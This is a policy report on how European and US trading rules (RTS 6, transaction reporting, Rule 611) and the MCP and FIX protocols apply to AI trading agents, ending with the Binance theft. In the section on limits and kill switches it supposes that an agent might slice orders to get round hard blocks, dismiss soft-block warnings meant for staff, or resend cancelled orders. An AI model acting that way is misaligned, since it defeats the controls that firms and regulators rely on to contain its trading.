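ESMA has addressed varying answers only in relation to pre-trade limits. In its briefing, it tells firms setting these limits to consider all the signals that might reach their trading systems, including those from "non-deterministic" technology such as generative AI. This helps contain a bad decision but doesn't explain how to test for one.

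Firms that buy their software may have particular trouble. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025), by Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Most wrote their own programs and ran their own simulations. Those that used outside algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some understood poorly how the vendor had developed them. A firm that rents a large language model will usually know even less about how its supplier built it. Yet RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable.

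### When a change is material

RTS 6 requires a review before any material change but does not define "material change". ESMA's briefing describes it broadly as any modification that may alter a program's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. Examples include new decision logic, a new market, a different outside supplier and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting after such changes.

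By that description, most updates to an agent's underlying model are material, and so are many edits to its written instructions. If a supplier updates its model every month, a firm has to run twelve reviews a year for that agent alone, and it can run them only if the supplier gives notice. A firm might do better to insist on a fixed version and upgrade when it is ready. The annual self-assessment has a similar weakness, because the model a firm assessed in January may no longer be in use by March.

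Small changes can also add up. If a firm recalibrates an agent 20 times and each change raises its average order size by 3 percent, the orders end up about 80 percent larger, although no single change looked important. ESMA warns firms about this risk but does not say when the total becomes material.

An agent that keeps notes on past trades and consults them later may behave differently in June than in January, even though nobody has changed its code. The "material change" provisions are written for changes that one person makes and another can approve. A firm could address this by clearing the notes regularly or retesting the agent on a schedule, but RTS 6 requires neither.

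In the FCA's review, most of the ten firms had a clear and consistent definition of a material change. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not, and some checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. So the concept works for conventional programs, at least at firms that specialise in them, but the review did not test it on language models.

### Limits, alerts and the kill switch

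Pre-trade checks suit agents much better, because they examine the order and not the reasoning behind it. An order for a million shares breaks a limit of 10,000 no matter who or what sent it. To keep a program from getting stuck in a loop, ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of small orders with the size of the large order they came from, a check that would have stopped Knight in 2012.

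Two details suit agents less well. RTS 6 requires a strategy to be switched off after it has run a set number of times, but an agent that reasons afresh each time has no obvious unit to count. Firms could count its orders or its spending instead. ESMA recommends adding "soft blocks", warnings that a trader must actively override, to the hard blocks that traders cannot override. A soft block works by making a person stop and think, so the protection is lost if an agent can dismiss the warning. The warning needs to go to a member of staff. ESMA also says traders should not be able to get round a hard block by slicing up the order, which an agent trying to complete its task might well attempt.

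Real-time monitoring does not depend on how a program works, but it may come too late. The rule allows an alert five seconds after the event. At the rate Knight accumulated unwanted shares, five seconds would have added about $12.5 million to its positions.

The kill switch in RTS 6 cancels unfilled orders but does not stop the program that sent them, so an agent that is still running could send them again. A separate provision on business continuity requires arrangements for shutting the program down. A firm using an agent needs both, and probably needs to stop the agent before cancelling its orders.

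### One person or one algorithm

Some of the code's assumptions are built into trade reports. Firms in the EU and Britain must report their trades to regulators, who use the reports to look for insider dealing and manipulation. One field identifies who within the firm made the investment decision, and another identifies who was responsible for carrying it out. Each field takes the identification code of one person or one algorithm.

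Suppose a portfolio manager tells an agent to cut a fund's holdings of European banks by about a tenth this week, without moving prices much. On Tuesday the agent sells 40,000 shares in one bank and none in another. The manager decided to sell bank shares and the agent chose the bank, the day and the quantity, but the field can record only the manager or the agent.

Britain's newest reporting rules, in the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments (Record Keeping, Transaction Reporting...) Instrument* (2026), require a firm to use its own criteria to determine who had primary responsibility when several people or algorithms share an investment decision. One firm could therefore report the manager and another the agent for identical trades, though the FCA expects the person named to have had some practical involvement. The wording is also inconsistent, because the firm's criteria must identify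 "the person" primarily responsible for an investment decision but "the person or algorithm" for execution. This may be loose drafting, or it may mean that a manager who shares a decision with an agent must always be the one named.

The reports also don't show whether firms are using the same model. Each firm makes up its own codes for its algorithms, so if 30 firms sold on the advice of one language model, their reports might show 30 unrelated codes, or a mixture of codes and managers. The Bank of England feared that such selling, driven by similar models, could deepen a fall in prices.

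An investor's own agent does not appear in the report. If a private client uses an agent to send orders through a broker, the report lists the client as the buyer or seller. Another field identifies anyone with legal authority to make decisions for the client, but it accepts only the identifier of a person or a legal entity, and an agent is neither.

The person-or-algorithm choice is technically easy to change. An algorithm's code can be up to 50 characters long, so firms could agree to put the model's name and version in it, as FIX users put new information into private fields. The FCA could also add a new value for decisions shared between a person and an agent. In the same set of rules, it added the value "NPEX", which trading venues will use when a person took the decision but the venue does not have to identify them.

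Changing the field is costly because every firm, trading venue and reporting service must change its systems together. When the FCA consulted on the new rules, the FIA (2026), the futures industry's trade association, asked it to reduce the need for repeated system changes and to avoid unnecessary divergence from international standards. The new rules take effect on 3 April 2028, and the FCA planned to consult on the technical format in October 2026. Changing the field before firms have built their systems would add little to the cost and would avoid a second round of system changes later.

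The FCA probably kept the field in this revision because trades by agents had not yet caused it much trouble. Lock-in does not explain the decision, since the FCA was rewriting the whole report and could have changed the field. The equivalent question is still open in the EU. ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) came with a call for evidence on combining three overlapping reporting regimes, which would be a natural occasion to revisit the field.

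### Reviews that changed little

MiFID II required a review of its algorithmic trading provisions by March 2020. Brexit and the pandemic delayed it, and ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) appeared eighteen months late. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021), ESMA found no fundamental problems and concluded that the regime had broadly met its objectives. ESMA also proposed some adjustments, one of which would have extended the definition of algorithmic trading to some trades that dealers make with clients away from exchanges, according to Linklaters' *ESMA report proposes changes to scope of MiFID II algorithmic trading*.

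ESMA had drafted RTS 6, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The exchanges had already adapted to the regime, and their association told ESMA that any changes should be "limited and targeted" (FESE, 2021). Their approval of the rules is good evidence that neither wanted to rewrite them from scratch, but it does little to show that the rules were the best available.

The FCA's 2025 review was more thorough because it compared firms' documents with each duty in RTS 6. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade checks, and self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018, though some still omitted whole parts of the regulation, such as outsourcing. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal assurances of improvement from two firms. It treated the shortcomings as failures to follow the rules and did not propose changing the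 rules.

ESMA's 2026 briefing followed a May 2022 accident in which a mistaken order at Citigroup caused a brief crash in Nordic share prices. ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade checks in 2024 and found that practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing interprets RTS 6 without amending it, so ESMA can update its advice on AI quickly, but a firm does not break the law merely by ignoring that advice.

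Britain's departure from the EU has made little difference to these rules. Britain has been able to change the code on its own since the end of 2020, but the FCA was still testing firms against RTS 6 in 2025. Angeloni's *FCA unveils consultation into repealing MiFID organisational requirements* reports that the FCA expected little to change for firms when it consulted on moving related MiFID requirements into its own handbook. The largest changes are to reporting, and they will arrive more than seven years after Britain stopped applying EU law. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts the report from 65 fields to 52 and drops 7 million instruments that trade only on EU venues. The FCA has used its freedom mainly to cut compliance costs, and it expects these changes to save firms more than £100 million a year. Many firms trade in both places, and a separate British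 code for algorithms would have required them to maintain two sets of tests and records.

The code is entrenched in the sense that regulators keep interpreting it and nobody with the power to replace it has tried. Firms' paperwork also follows its structure. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, gives firms a self-assessment template that follows RTS 6 article by article, and ESMA now expects all firms to work that way. Harmful lock-in is harder to show, because the obvious alternative, the CFTC's three short principles, has no published record of producing better results.

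### A broad definition and narrower duties

Critics of detailed rules would say that Europe did what Tarbert warned the CFTC against, and fixed one model of trading in law. The definition dates from a 2011 draft, and the duties from a text that the Commission adopted in July 2016. Together they describe a program with identifiable versions, a trader in charge of it and a yearly check that it still works. They are a poor fit for an agent that changes every month and whose behaviour depends partly on that morning's inputs. The EU's newer AI Act does not solve this problem, because it does not currently treat AI-based trading as a high-risk use, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

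The EU definition of algorithmic trading depends on whether software sets the terms of an order, whatever kind of program it is. It therefore covered agents before anyone had built one, and the EU did not need a new law to include them. Most of the duties are also general. RTS 6, for example, requires a firm to prevent unintended behaviour but lets it choose the method. The rules set few fixed numbers, such as the five-second limit for alerts, and these cause agents no special difficulty.

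The reply is right about coverage, and Europe is better placed than the American futures market, where a developer's duties depend on what each exchange requires. But the definition covers nearly everything, so it does little to distinguish one program from another. ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. A program that splits orders on a timetable and an agent that invents its own strategy fall under the same testing duty. RTS 6 adjusts that duty only for the scale and complexity of the firm's business and for whether the program makes investment decisions or just carries them out.

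Regulators could correct this without changing the definition. RTS 6 could require repeated runs for software whose answers vary, and a new test whenever a supplier changes the model. The EU amendment would need a draft from ESMA and the Commission's approval. The FCA could amend Britain's copy with the Treasury's consent.

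## The US order protection rule: reopening a rule after twenty years

European regulators can amend their algorithmic trading code but have shown little wish to replace it. The SEC, by contrast, now wants to abolish Rule 611, around which American brokers and exchanges have organised share trading for two decades. The rule is part of Regulation NMS ("national market system"), which the SEC adopted in 2005. It stops a trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. It is usually called the order protection rule or the trade-through rule, since a trade that ignores a better price "trades through" that price.

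### One order, three exchanges

A broker has to buy 1,000 shares for a client, and three exchanges display these offers to sell:

| Exchange | Best offer | Next offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 shares at $20.00 | 400 shares at $20.01 |
| B | 300 shares at $20.01 | None |
| C | 1,000 shares at $20.02 | None |

Buying everything on C for $20,020 would be simplest, but Rule 611 prevents this, because C may not sell at $20.02 while A and B display lower prices. If the broker sends C an ordinary order, C has to cancel it or pass it on. So the broker's software sends 200 shares to A, 300 to B and 500 to C at the same moment. It marks each part as an "intermarket sweep order", which means that the broker is dealing with the better prices itself and that C can trade at once. The client pays $20,013, which is $7 less than buying everything on C.

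The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, so the broker can ignore the 400 shares at $20.01 on A, which would have saved another $4. It also lets any venue match the best price. A dealer could sell the client all 1,000 shares at $20.00 without going to an exchange, and the seller who offered $20.00 on A would sell nothing.

A large investor can lose money by following the rule. If traders on C notice the purchase on A and raise their price by two cents before the order for the remaining 500 shares arrives, those shares cost an extra $10, which is more than the $7 saving.

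### Three votes to two

Before 2005, a weaker trade-through rule covered shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange but not those on Nasdaq. The exchanges passed orders to one another over a link that gave the recipient up to 30 seconds to respond. This delay held back electronic markets competing with trading floors.

SEC economists found that about one trade in 40 in 2003 had ignored a better price, at a cost of $321 million. Most of the commissioners thought that small investors would often fail to notice when this happened to them. They also expected people to display more orders if others could not bypass those orders, which would make large trades cheaper. They valued this at $755 million a year, assuming a 5 percent improvement. The rule would also back up a broker's duty of best execution, the legal obligation to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available.

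The SEC adopted the rule by three votes to two. William Donaldson, its Republican chairman, sided with the two Democrats, according to Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC*. The two other Republicans replied in the 44-page *Dissent of Commissioners Cynthia A. Glassman and Paul S. Atkins*. Glassman and Atkins (2005) called $321 million a "rounding error" in a market that traded $16.8 trillion a year, or about $19 for every million dollars traded. They also objected to the SEC's counting method. If a broker bought 10,000 shares when only 3,000 were on offer at the best price, the economists could count the whole order as having missed that price. Counting only the displayed shares reduced the affected portion of Nasdaq's volume from 7.9 percent to 1.9 percent.

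Their best evidence was Nasdaq, which had become automated and well connected without a trade-through rule. They suggested improving the links between markets first and adopting the rule only if investors still needed it, or phasing it in so that the SEC could learn from each stage.

Glassman and Atkins also predicted that trading would fragment. They expected traders to place orders on their second-choice exchange to be first in line at its best price, and they expected the rule to support exchanges that could not otherwise compete. They were wrong, however, to fear that the SEC's approval process would keep new exchanges out.

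### What firms built on the rule

In 2005 American shares traded on eight exchanges and on Nasdaq, which was not yet formally an exchange. By June 2026 there were 17 exchanges, and three more had approval to open, according to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). Ten of the 17 each had less than 1 percent of trading.

Network effects normally make it hard for a new market to attract its first users. Rule 611 largely removed that obstacle. Once a new exchange displayed the best price for a share, other venues could not trade at a worse price, so brokers needed some way to reach the new exchange. The rule did not require them to connect directly, and most smaller brokers pay a larger broker to route their orders. In January 2026 only 18 brokers sent orders directly to all 17 exchanges, but they accounted for 59 percent of the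 dollar volume on exchanges.

The SEC estimates that a broker connected to every exchange pays the exchanges about $5.7 million a year, of which $2.6 million is for connections and the rest is for data feeds. Such a broker typically pays for the feeds twice because it uses the data in two ways. A Bank of America executive put the cost of adding one more exchange at $1.5 million, plus $200,000 a year for maintenance.

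Exchanges also send their best prices and trades to shared data feeds and divide the revenue, which came to more than $300 million in 2024. A formula pays them about half of it for displaying prices and half for trading, so an exchange can earn money from prices that few people trade on. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, one of the small newcomers, got close to 60 percent of its 2024 revenue this way. In June 2026 the exchanges that share the revenue proposed limiting the payments for displaying prices.

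Speed also became more valuable. The exchanges keep their computers in three New Jersey towns, and a signal takes a few hundred millionths of a second to travel between them. A trader with a faster link can see a price change in one town and trade at the old price in another. Firms spent heavily on fast links. Exchanges added order types to deal with the rule and with faster traders. By one estimate, there were 2,000 variations of these order types.

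The rule was only one cause of all this. The SEC also blames the revenue formula and the prices that exchanges can charge for their own data, and about half of the ten newer exchanges had already been operating as other kinds of trading platform. The rule is harder to defend by its original aim of getting people to display their orders. On the typical exchange, hidden orders rose from 16 percent of share trading in early 2015 to 31 percent by mid-2025. About half of all trading now takes place off the exchanges.

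### A maximum fee that became the usual fee

Because Rule 611 required brokers to deal with whichever exchange had the best price, that exchange could charge a high fee for access to that price. So in 2005 the SEC capped the fee at 0.3 cents a share, or $3 on the 1,000 shares in the example. Glassman and Atkins cited the cap as a regulation that the SEC needed only because of Rule 611.

Many exchanges set their fees close to the cap and used the money to pay rebates to traders who posted orders. The SEC had meant the cap to guard against outliers, but it became something like a standard price. Exchanges and the trading firms that collected rebates had little reason to want the cap lowered.

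In 2024 the SEC decided to let some shares trade in steps of half a cent instead of one cent. A fee of 0.3 cents, which was 30 percent of the old step, is 60 percent of the new one. If one exchange charges buyers 0.3 cents and another pays them 0.25 cents, as some exchanges do to attract orders, the difference is 0.55 cents, more than the new step. The price that Rule 611 treats as better could then cost the buyer more after fees.

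The SEC therefore cut the cap to 0.1 cents, but it postponed the change until November 2026, and in February 2026 it received a request for a further delay. The 2005 figure still applied in June 2026. Like the 250-point trigger for trading halts, it was a single number that a regulator could replace in one sentence, yet it lasted about twenty years. Cboe, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange have told the SEC that repealing Rule 611 would require it to change or drop the cap.

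### Atkins returns

The SEC reviewed the structure of the stock market in 2010. In 2015 it set up an advisory committee, which spent its first meeting on Rule 611. SEC staff gave the committee figures showing how much trading had moved off the exchanges, but the rule stayed in place.

Atkins, who had left the commission in 2008, returned as its chairman in 2025. The SEC held roundtables on the rule that September and December. On 11 June 2026 it proposed to repeal the rule and a related ban on displaying a price to buy that equals or exceeds another exchange's price to sell. The vote was unanimous, but the five-seat commission had only three members, all Republicans (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). "I've opposed the trade-through rule since its inception," Atkins said.

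The SEC argues that the rule has served its purpose because fast links now connect the markets, brokers can buy good routing software, and the duty of best execution would remain. The public could comment until 17 August. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that in October a senior SEC official said repeal was likely in the first quarter of 2027, along with decisions on access fees and market data. Brokers have to comply with the old rule until the SEC adopts a final one.

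### Who wants repeal

These positions come from the SEC's account of the roundtables and letters and, for Citadel Securities and SIFMA, from Chmiel (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*:

| Who | Position | What they say goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, a retail broker | Repeal | The rule keeps unnecessary exchanges in business, and everybody pays for them |
| T. Rowe Price, a fund manager | Repeal | The new exchanges offer nothing that the old ones lacked |
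| Nasdaq | Critical of the rule | Displayed markets compete mostly on speed and fees, so trading moves out of sight |
| Healthy Markets, an investor group | Change the rule | Large investors have to make small trades that give away their plans |
| Citadel Securities, a trading firm | Keep the rule | After repeal, retail orders could leave the exchanges, and people would display fewer prices there |
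| SIFMA, a brokers' trade group | Worried about repeal | Brokers could go on paying for every exchange's data but lose the rule's protection on price |

The main disagreement is over whether brokers would disconnect from small exchanges. Joe Mecane of Citadel Securities told the first roundtable that repeal would not save much, because firms have already connected and best execution would make it hard to leave. The SEC's analysis partly supports him. A big investor's order usually exceeds the total shares available at the best price across all exchanges, so its broker needs access to most exchanges anyway. The SEC says the savings on data and connections are uncertain. Repeal should at least make it harder for a new exchange to get started, since brokers could ignore the exchange until it had something to offer.

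Opponents also worry about the national best bid and offer (NBBO), the best displayed prices across all exchanges (Basar, *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO*, September 2026). Dealers who fill retail orders off the exchanges measure their prices against this benchmark. If fewer people displayed good prices, the benchmark would get worse, and a dealer could appear to beat it while giving customers a worse deal than before. Citadel Securities, one of the largest of these dealers, might gain if retail orders left the exchanges, which makes its warning more credible.

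The cost of small exchanges is also negligible by the measure Atkins used against the rule in 2005. Mecane estimated that small share and options exchanges cost the industry about $375 million a year. Investors traded over $20 trillion of shares in January 2026 alone, and at that rate the cost is less than $2 per million dollars traded.

Of the American and European trading rules considered so far, Rule 611 comes closest to the avoidable error that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, because two commissioners set out an alternative before the SEC adopted the rule. It is less clear that their alternative would have been better. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange still had about 80 percent of trading in the shares it listed. Rule 611 protected only prices that a computer could trade on immediately, which gave the exchange a strong reason to automate. The rule may have been a useful one that the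 SEC kept too long.

### What reopened it

The SEC could always have repealed the rule alone, by a majority vote, so the rule was never locked in as firmly as a message format like FIX. The SEC also reopened it without a crash, whereas most changes to the circuit breakers followed one. Evidence accumulated, but much of it was available by 2015, and the main arguments date from 2005. The decisive change was probably in who ran the commission. Chairman Donaldson's vote decided the rule's adoption in 2005, and twenty years later one of the commissioners who had voted against it was chairman.

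Support had also shifted, but not all in one direction. Many institutional investors favoured a trade-through rule in 2004, while in 2025 T. Rowe Price called for repeal. Citadel, whose investment group had opposed the rule in 2004, moved the other way. Schmerken (2026) reports in *SEC’s Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate* that many people who sent comment letters in 2026 agreed that the rule had fragmented trading. People who want to trade shares on blockchains had also begun to call for repeal. Basar (2026), in *SEC Moves Towards ‘Tokenized Field of Dreams’*, described the rule as one of the biggest barriers to this kind of trading. Some blockchain markets set prices by formula, and under Rule 611 they would also have to check every trade against the prices on 17 exchanges.

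Repeal is also easier than replacement. Firms that have spent money complying with a rule have a reason to resist a new one, but a broker can keep using the same router after repeal. The harder work is changing the rules that depend on Rule 611. The SEC's proposal has to amend the market access rule, exchanges would need to rewrite their rulebooks, and the limit up-limit down plan also refers to Rule 611. A later commission could bring the rule back through the same procedure, and brokers would have little to rebuild if they had kept their routers and connections.

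## How AI agents connect to brokers and exchanges

An AI agent's order travels from broker to exchange over the same connections as any other order, and repealing Rule 611 would leave those connections in place. The connection between agent and broker is new. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) dates brokers' first connections for agents to about February 2026. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software.

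### One order, from instruction to exchange

Suppose a customer links an AI app to a brokerage account and types, "Put about $15,000 into Nvidia today, but don't pay more than $150 a share."

1. The app asks the broker's MCP server, a program that offers the broker's services to agents, which "tools" it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain English and the inputs it needs. One tool places orders.
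2. The model decides to buy 100 shares and writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the inputs. The app sends it to the broker's server with a code proving that the customer has given the app access to the account.
3. The server turns the call into an order in the broker's own system.
4. The broker runs its pre-trade risk checks.
5. The broker sends the order to an exchange, often as a FIX message.
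6. The exchange reports the trade to the broker, and the result goes back to the model, which tells the customer.

The inputs might be `"symbol":"NVDA","side":"buy","quantity":100,"limit_price":150`. In FIX the same order is `55=NVDA|54=1|38=100|40=2|44=150`. Both contain what the exchange needs but omit the customer's original request. If the model misread $15,000 as 15,000 shares, the order would be worth $2.25 million and a credit check would probably block it, but an order for 100 shares in the wrong company could pass every check.

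At several points somebody has to decide what to record:

| | What the broker normally has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The customer's account, and often the name of the app | Which model, in which version, chose the order |
| Permission | Proof that the customer let the app trade | Limits on money or securities, unless the broker sets them |
| Intent | The order | The customer's instruction |
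| Responsibility | Terms that the customer accepted | Certainty that a court would apply them to an agent's mistake |

Robinhood, an American retail broker, told Adoni that its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. But MCP does not require an app to send the conversation to the broker, so a broker whose customers use another company's app needs some other way to get it. Robinhood also said customers are "solely responsible" for their agents' actions.

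Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects the first question in a lawsuit to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. Doing so would require records of the customer's instruction, the data the model saw, the model version that acted, and the broker's checks and warnings. The customer, the AI company and the broker each hold some of these records, and there seems to be no common format for combining them.

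### What MCP fixes and what it leaves open

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year, while Anthropic still controlled it. Salomon, by contrast, had shared control of FIX before most of its competitors joined. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anyone can propose a change, and a group of maintainers decides whether to accept it.

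MCP saves work in the same way as FIX, since each broker and each AI company builds its own side once.

MCP standardizes how an app finds a broker's tools, calls them and receives results, but not what the tools are. One broker might call its tool `place_order` and another `submit_trade`, and the inputs can differ too. In FIX, by contrast, tag 38 is always the number of shares. These differences between brokers matter less for AI agents because a language model can read a tool's description and adapt, provided the description is accurate and complete.

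Two firms that connect through FIX test the connection together first, but a customer can link an AI app to a broker through MCP in a few minutes, and the two companies may never have tested it. This makes MCP quicker to adopt, but if a model uses a tool incorrectly, the customer may be the first to find out.

Some financial firms want a tighter version of MCP. Bloomberg, which supplies data and trading software, is contributing two additions through MCP's financial services interest group, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. "Interceptors" can check messages between an agent and a server, and "variants" let one server present its tools differently to different apps. A broker could use an interceptor to block an order before it reaches the broker's system. The foundation also has working groups on how agents prove their identity, how they pass permissions to one another and how to trace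 their actions.

### Removing sessions in under five months

Until July 2026, an app had to open each MCP connection with a "handshake", in which it and the server agreed on a version and on what each could do. The server could then issue a session ID for the app to attach to every later request. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) notes that the session ID, unlike the handshake, was optional for the server.

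Sessions caused trouble for large services, which run many copies of the same server. As Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a session tied the app to the copy that stored it, so operators had to route each request to that copy or give all the copies shared storage. Alexander (2026), who proposed abolishing sessions in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, wrote that after more than a year they still had no consistent meaning across apps.

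Alexander's proposal, dated 11 March, took effect in the 28 July version, along with a companion change that removed the handshake. Each request now carries a version number and a list of capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. If the server has to store something, such as a half-finished order, it gives the model a reference number to include in its next call.

The list of changes published by the Model Context Protocol (2026) includes two that matter for trading:

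- **Identity.** Apps "should" identify themselves on each request, but they do not have to. The app fills in this field itself, and in Jaiswal's example it contains only the app's name and version, with no mention of the model.
- **Broken connections.** If the connection fails while the server is replying, the app must send its request again as a new one. Suppose the broker had already accepted an order for 100 shares. Unless it recognises the repeat, the customer ends up with 200. In FIX the sender gives each order its own reference, in tag 11, which helps the broker to spot a repeat. MCP leaves this to each broker, which could make a similar reference one of the tool's required inputs.

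The speed of the change shows that MCP's maintainers can still rewrite a central part of the specification, though users may not adopt the new version. FIX's committee also published version 5.0 without trouble, but most firms stayed on older versions. An MCP server can support old and new versions side by side, as a FIX engine can, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many brokers have moved to the new one.

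There are two reasons to expect MCP upgrades to go better than FIX upgrades did. First, a broker can update its server for every app at once, without the firm-by-firm retesting that was the main cost of upgrading FIX. Second, a few AI companies make the most popular apps. If they stopped supporting the old version, brokers would have to update or lose those customers, just as brokers gave in when fund managers insisted on three FIX fields.

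The July version also made later changes slower. Before it, as Jaiswal notes, there was no formal policy on removing features. Now the maintainers must announce a removal at least twelve months in advance, so the features they marked in July cannot be removed before 28 July 2027. The July version removed the handshake and sessions without this wait because it also introduced the policy. Developers gain time to adapt, but a fault in how agents identify themselves or place orders could now take more than a year to remove.

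### FIX's plans for agents

Fund managers that want to use agents also have to deal with about thirty years of differences in how brokers use FIX. The manager that spent six months mapping its brokers' tags did so because the same tag could mean different things at different brokers. Rebecca Healey, who co-heads FIX's AI working group, told Global Trading that because of these differences an agent's model "falls apart straight from the start". Every other manager that wants to use agents has to do similar work for its own brokers.

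The cost comes from choices that FIX's designers made in the 1990s, when people wrote the software at both firms and could call each other to ask what a field meant. AI may also make those choices cheaper to correct. A coding agent could probably do much of the mapping and run the tests, which would lower the switching cost that kept firms on version 4.2, but it could not work out what a field meant if the broker never wrote it down.

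In December 2025 Global Trading reported the working group's plans for new information in FIX messages:

| Planned information | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Algorithm certification ID | Which tested program handled the order |
| Urgency | How quickly the investor wants the order done |
| Machine-led decision | Whether software made the trading decision, and in what capacity |
| Agent role | What job an agent did at each stage |
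| Agent intent | What the agent was trying to achieve |
| Audit tags | A trail of AI-generated decisions for people to check later |

Certification has progressed furthest. FIX Trading Community's *Trading & Data FIX Initiatives, March 2026* listed its guidance on testing algorithms as still in progress. The organization has since published the guidance, according to A-Team Insight's *FIX Trading Community Introduces New Recommended Practices for Algorithm Testing and Certification*. Firms can run tests electronically, issue a certificate containing an identifier and technical details of the algorithm, and share the certificate with other firms and regulators.

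A certificate suits a program that stays the same, but a firm would need a new one whenever an agent's model or written instructions changed. A certificate also cannot show that an agent understood a particular customer, so the plans for recording intent matter more. The group is now turning to agents' workflows and to sending FIX over "AI-native protocols", so an MCP tool call could one day carry standard FIX fields.

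This work is slow for a good reason. Hanane Dupouy-Moualil, who works on algorithmic trading at BSG and contributes to the group, told Global Trading that firms were already using agents for parts of their daily work, but that standardising tags was riskier and affected more people. If brokers need to record an agent's identity before FIX has a standard field for it, they will probably use private fields, and the next fund manager will have to map those too.

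### What brokers offer and how much agents trade

In June 2026, the broker ThinkMarkets released Chelsea AI, a connection that lets Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT operate a customer's account. Robinhood followed in July, and IG Group, eToro, MetaQuotes and Spotware also have connections. According to Adoni, MetaQuotes and Spotware own most of the platform software that retail brokers get from outside suppliers. A small broker can give agents access through these two companies without designing anything itself.

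The brokers limit what an agent can reach. Some put it in a separate account or bar it from customers' wallets. Robinhood's customers can cap the money and assets available to an agent, disconnect it immediately, and require their approval for each card payment. For trades, Robinhood says agents will show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate".

Crypto exchanges have long let customers' programs trade with an API key, a code that gives software access to an account, so an AI agent can trade this way without a special product. Exchanges can also cancel these keys without asking anyone. In November 2026, after a security concern at SignalPlus, a company whose software trades for its users, Binance and Deribit cancelled those users' keys, EconoTimes reported in *Binance and Deribit Revoke SignalPlus API Keys After Security Concern*. SignalPlus put the losses at under $82,000. Cancelling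 a key does not necessarily cancel orders the program has already placed, and Binance told users to check their positions and open orders on the exchange itself.

There seem to be no figures for agents' share of trading, but it is probably small. At least 50,000 of Robinhood's roughly 14 million active users, about 0.4 percent, showed interest in agent accounts in the first month. ThinkMarkets' chief executive said most customers used Chelsea AI for research, although the trading it generated was growing. Adoni reports that most models lost money and traded too much in public contests with real money. Newer models have come out since, so those results are weak evidence about today's agents.

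Large firms use AI widely but usually keep a person or a conventional program in charge of orders. Nearly half of the firms surveyed for Lyudvig (2026), *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, have generative AI in production. Almazora (2026) reports in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that big American banks use agents in trading, treasury and wealth management. But *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to sign off on every trade its system suggests. A-Team Insight describes an arrangement in which fast rule-based programs carry out the orders and an agent advises the trader who supervises those programs.

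In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), published in November, professional traders said the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in saying so, and their managers are less sure. In June, *AI could shrink trader roles*, an article on Risk.net, quoted one senior figure wondering whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Executives at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's fund arm thought hedging and bond trading were ready for automation. Even if agentic traders are a long way off, the intervention window may close sooner, because standards can settle while agents still do little trading. Most large managers and brokers had adopted FIX before algorithmic trading became common.

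### Dependence on a few model suppliers

Adoni found that nine of ten large brokers and platforms that had connected agents through MCP allowed Claude. One company's model can therefore reach customers at almost all of them. Many of these platforms also accept other models, so the finding does not mean that nine in ten agents use Claude.

MCP makes it easier to change AI supplier. A broker's server works with any app that follows the standard, so a retail customer can move from Claude to Gemini without changing broker. For a professional firm, the connection is the smaller part of the work of switching, because the firm has written its instructions for one model, tested that model's behaviour and persuaded its compliance staff to approve it. If a firm has 40 agents and retesting each one on a new model takes five days of staff time, the retesting takes 200 days, or about five months for two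 people.

A firm stays with FIX because other firms use it, but it would stay with a model because of its own earlier spending, whatever its competitors do. A firm that wants to keep its model may still have to change, because the supplier can retire it and make every customer retest at the same time. FIX has no owner who can withdraw version 4.2. A firm can limit the risk by keeping a second model tested and ready, but this costs money every year and helps only if the first model fails.

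Concentration can do harm even without lock-in. Making it easier to switch suppliers would not by itself prevent the herding that the Bank of England fears, because firms would also have to choose different models.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a large crypto exchange. They broke into two engineers' computers using a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then drained the money through a third computer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. On 20 October, they also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

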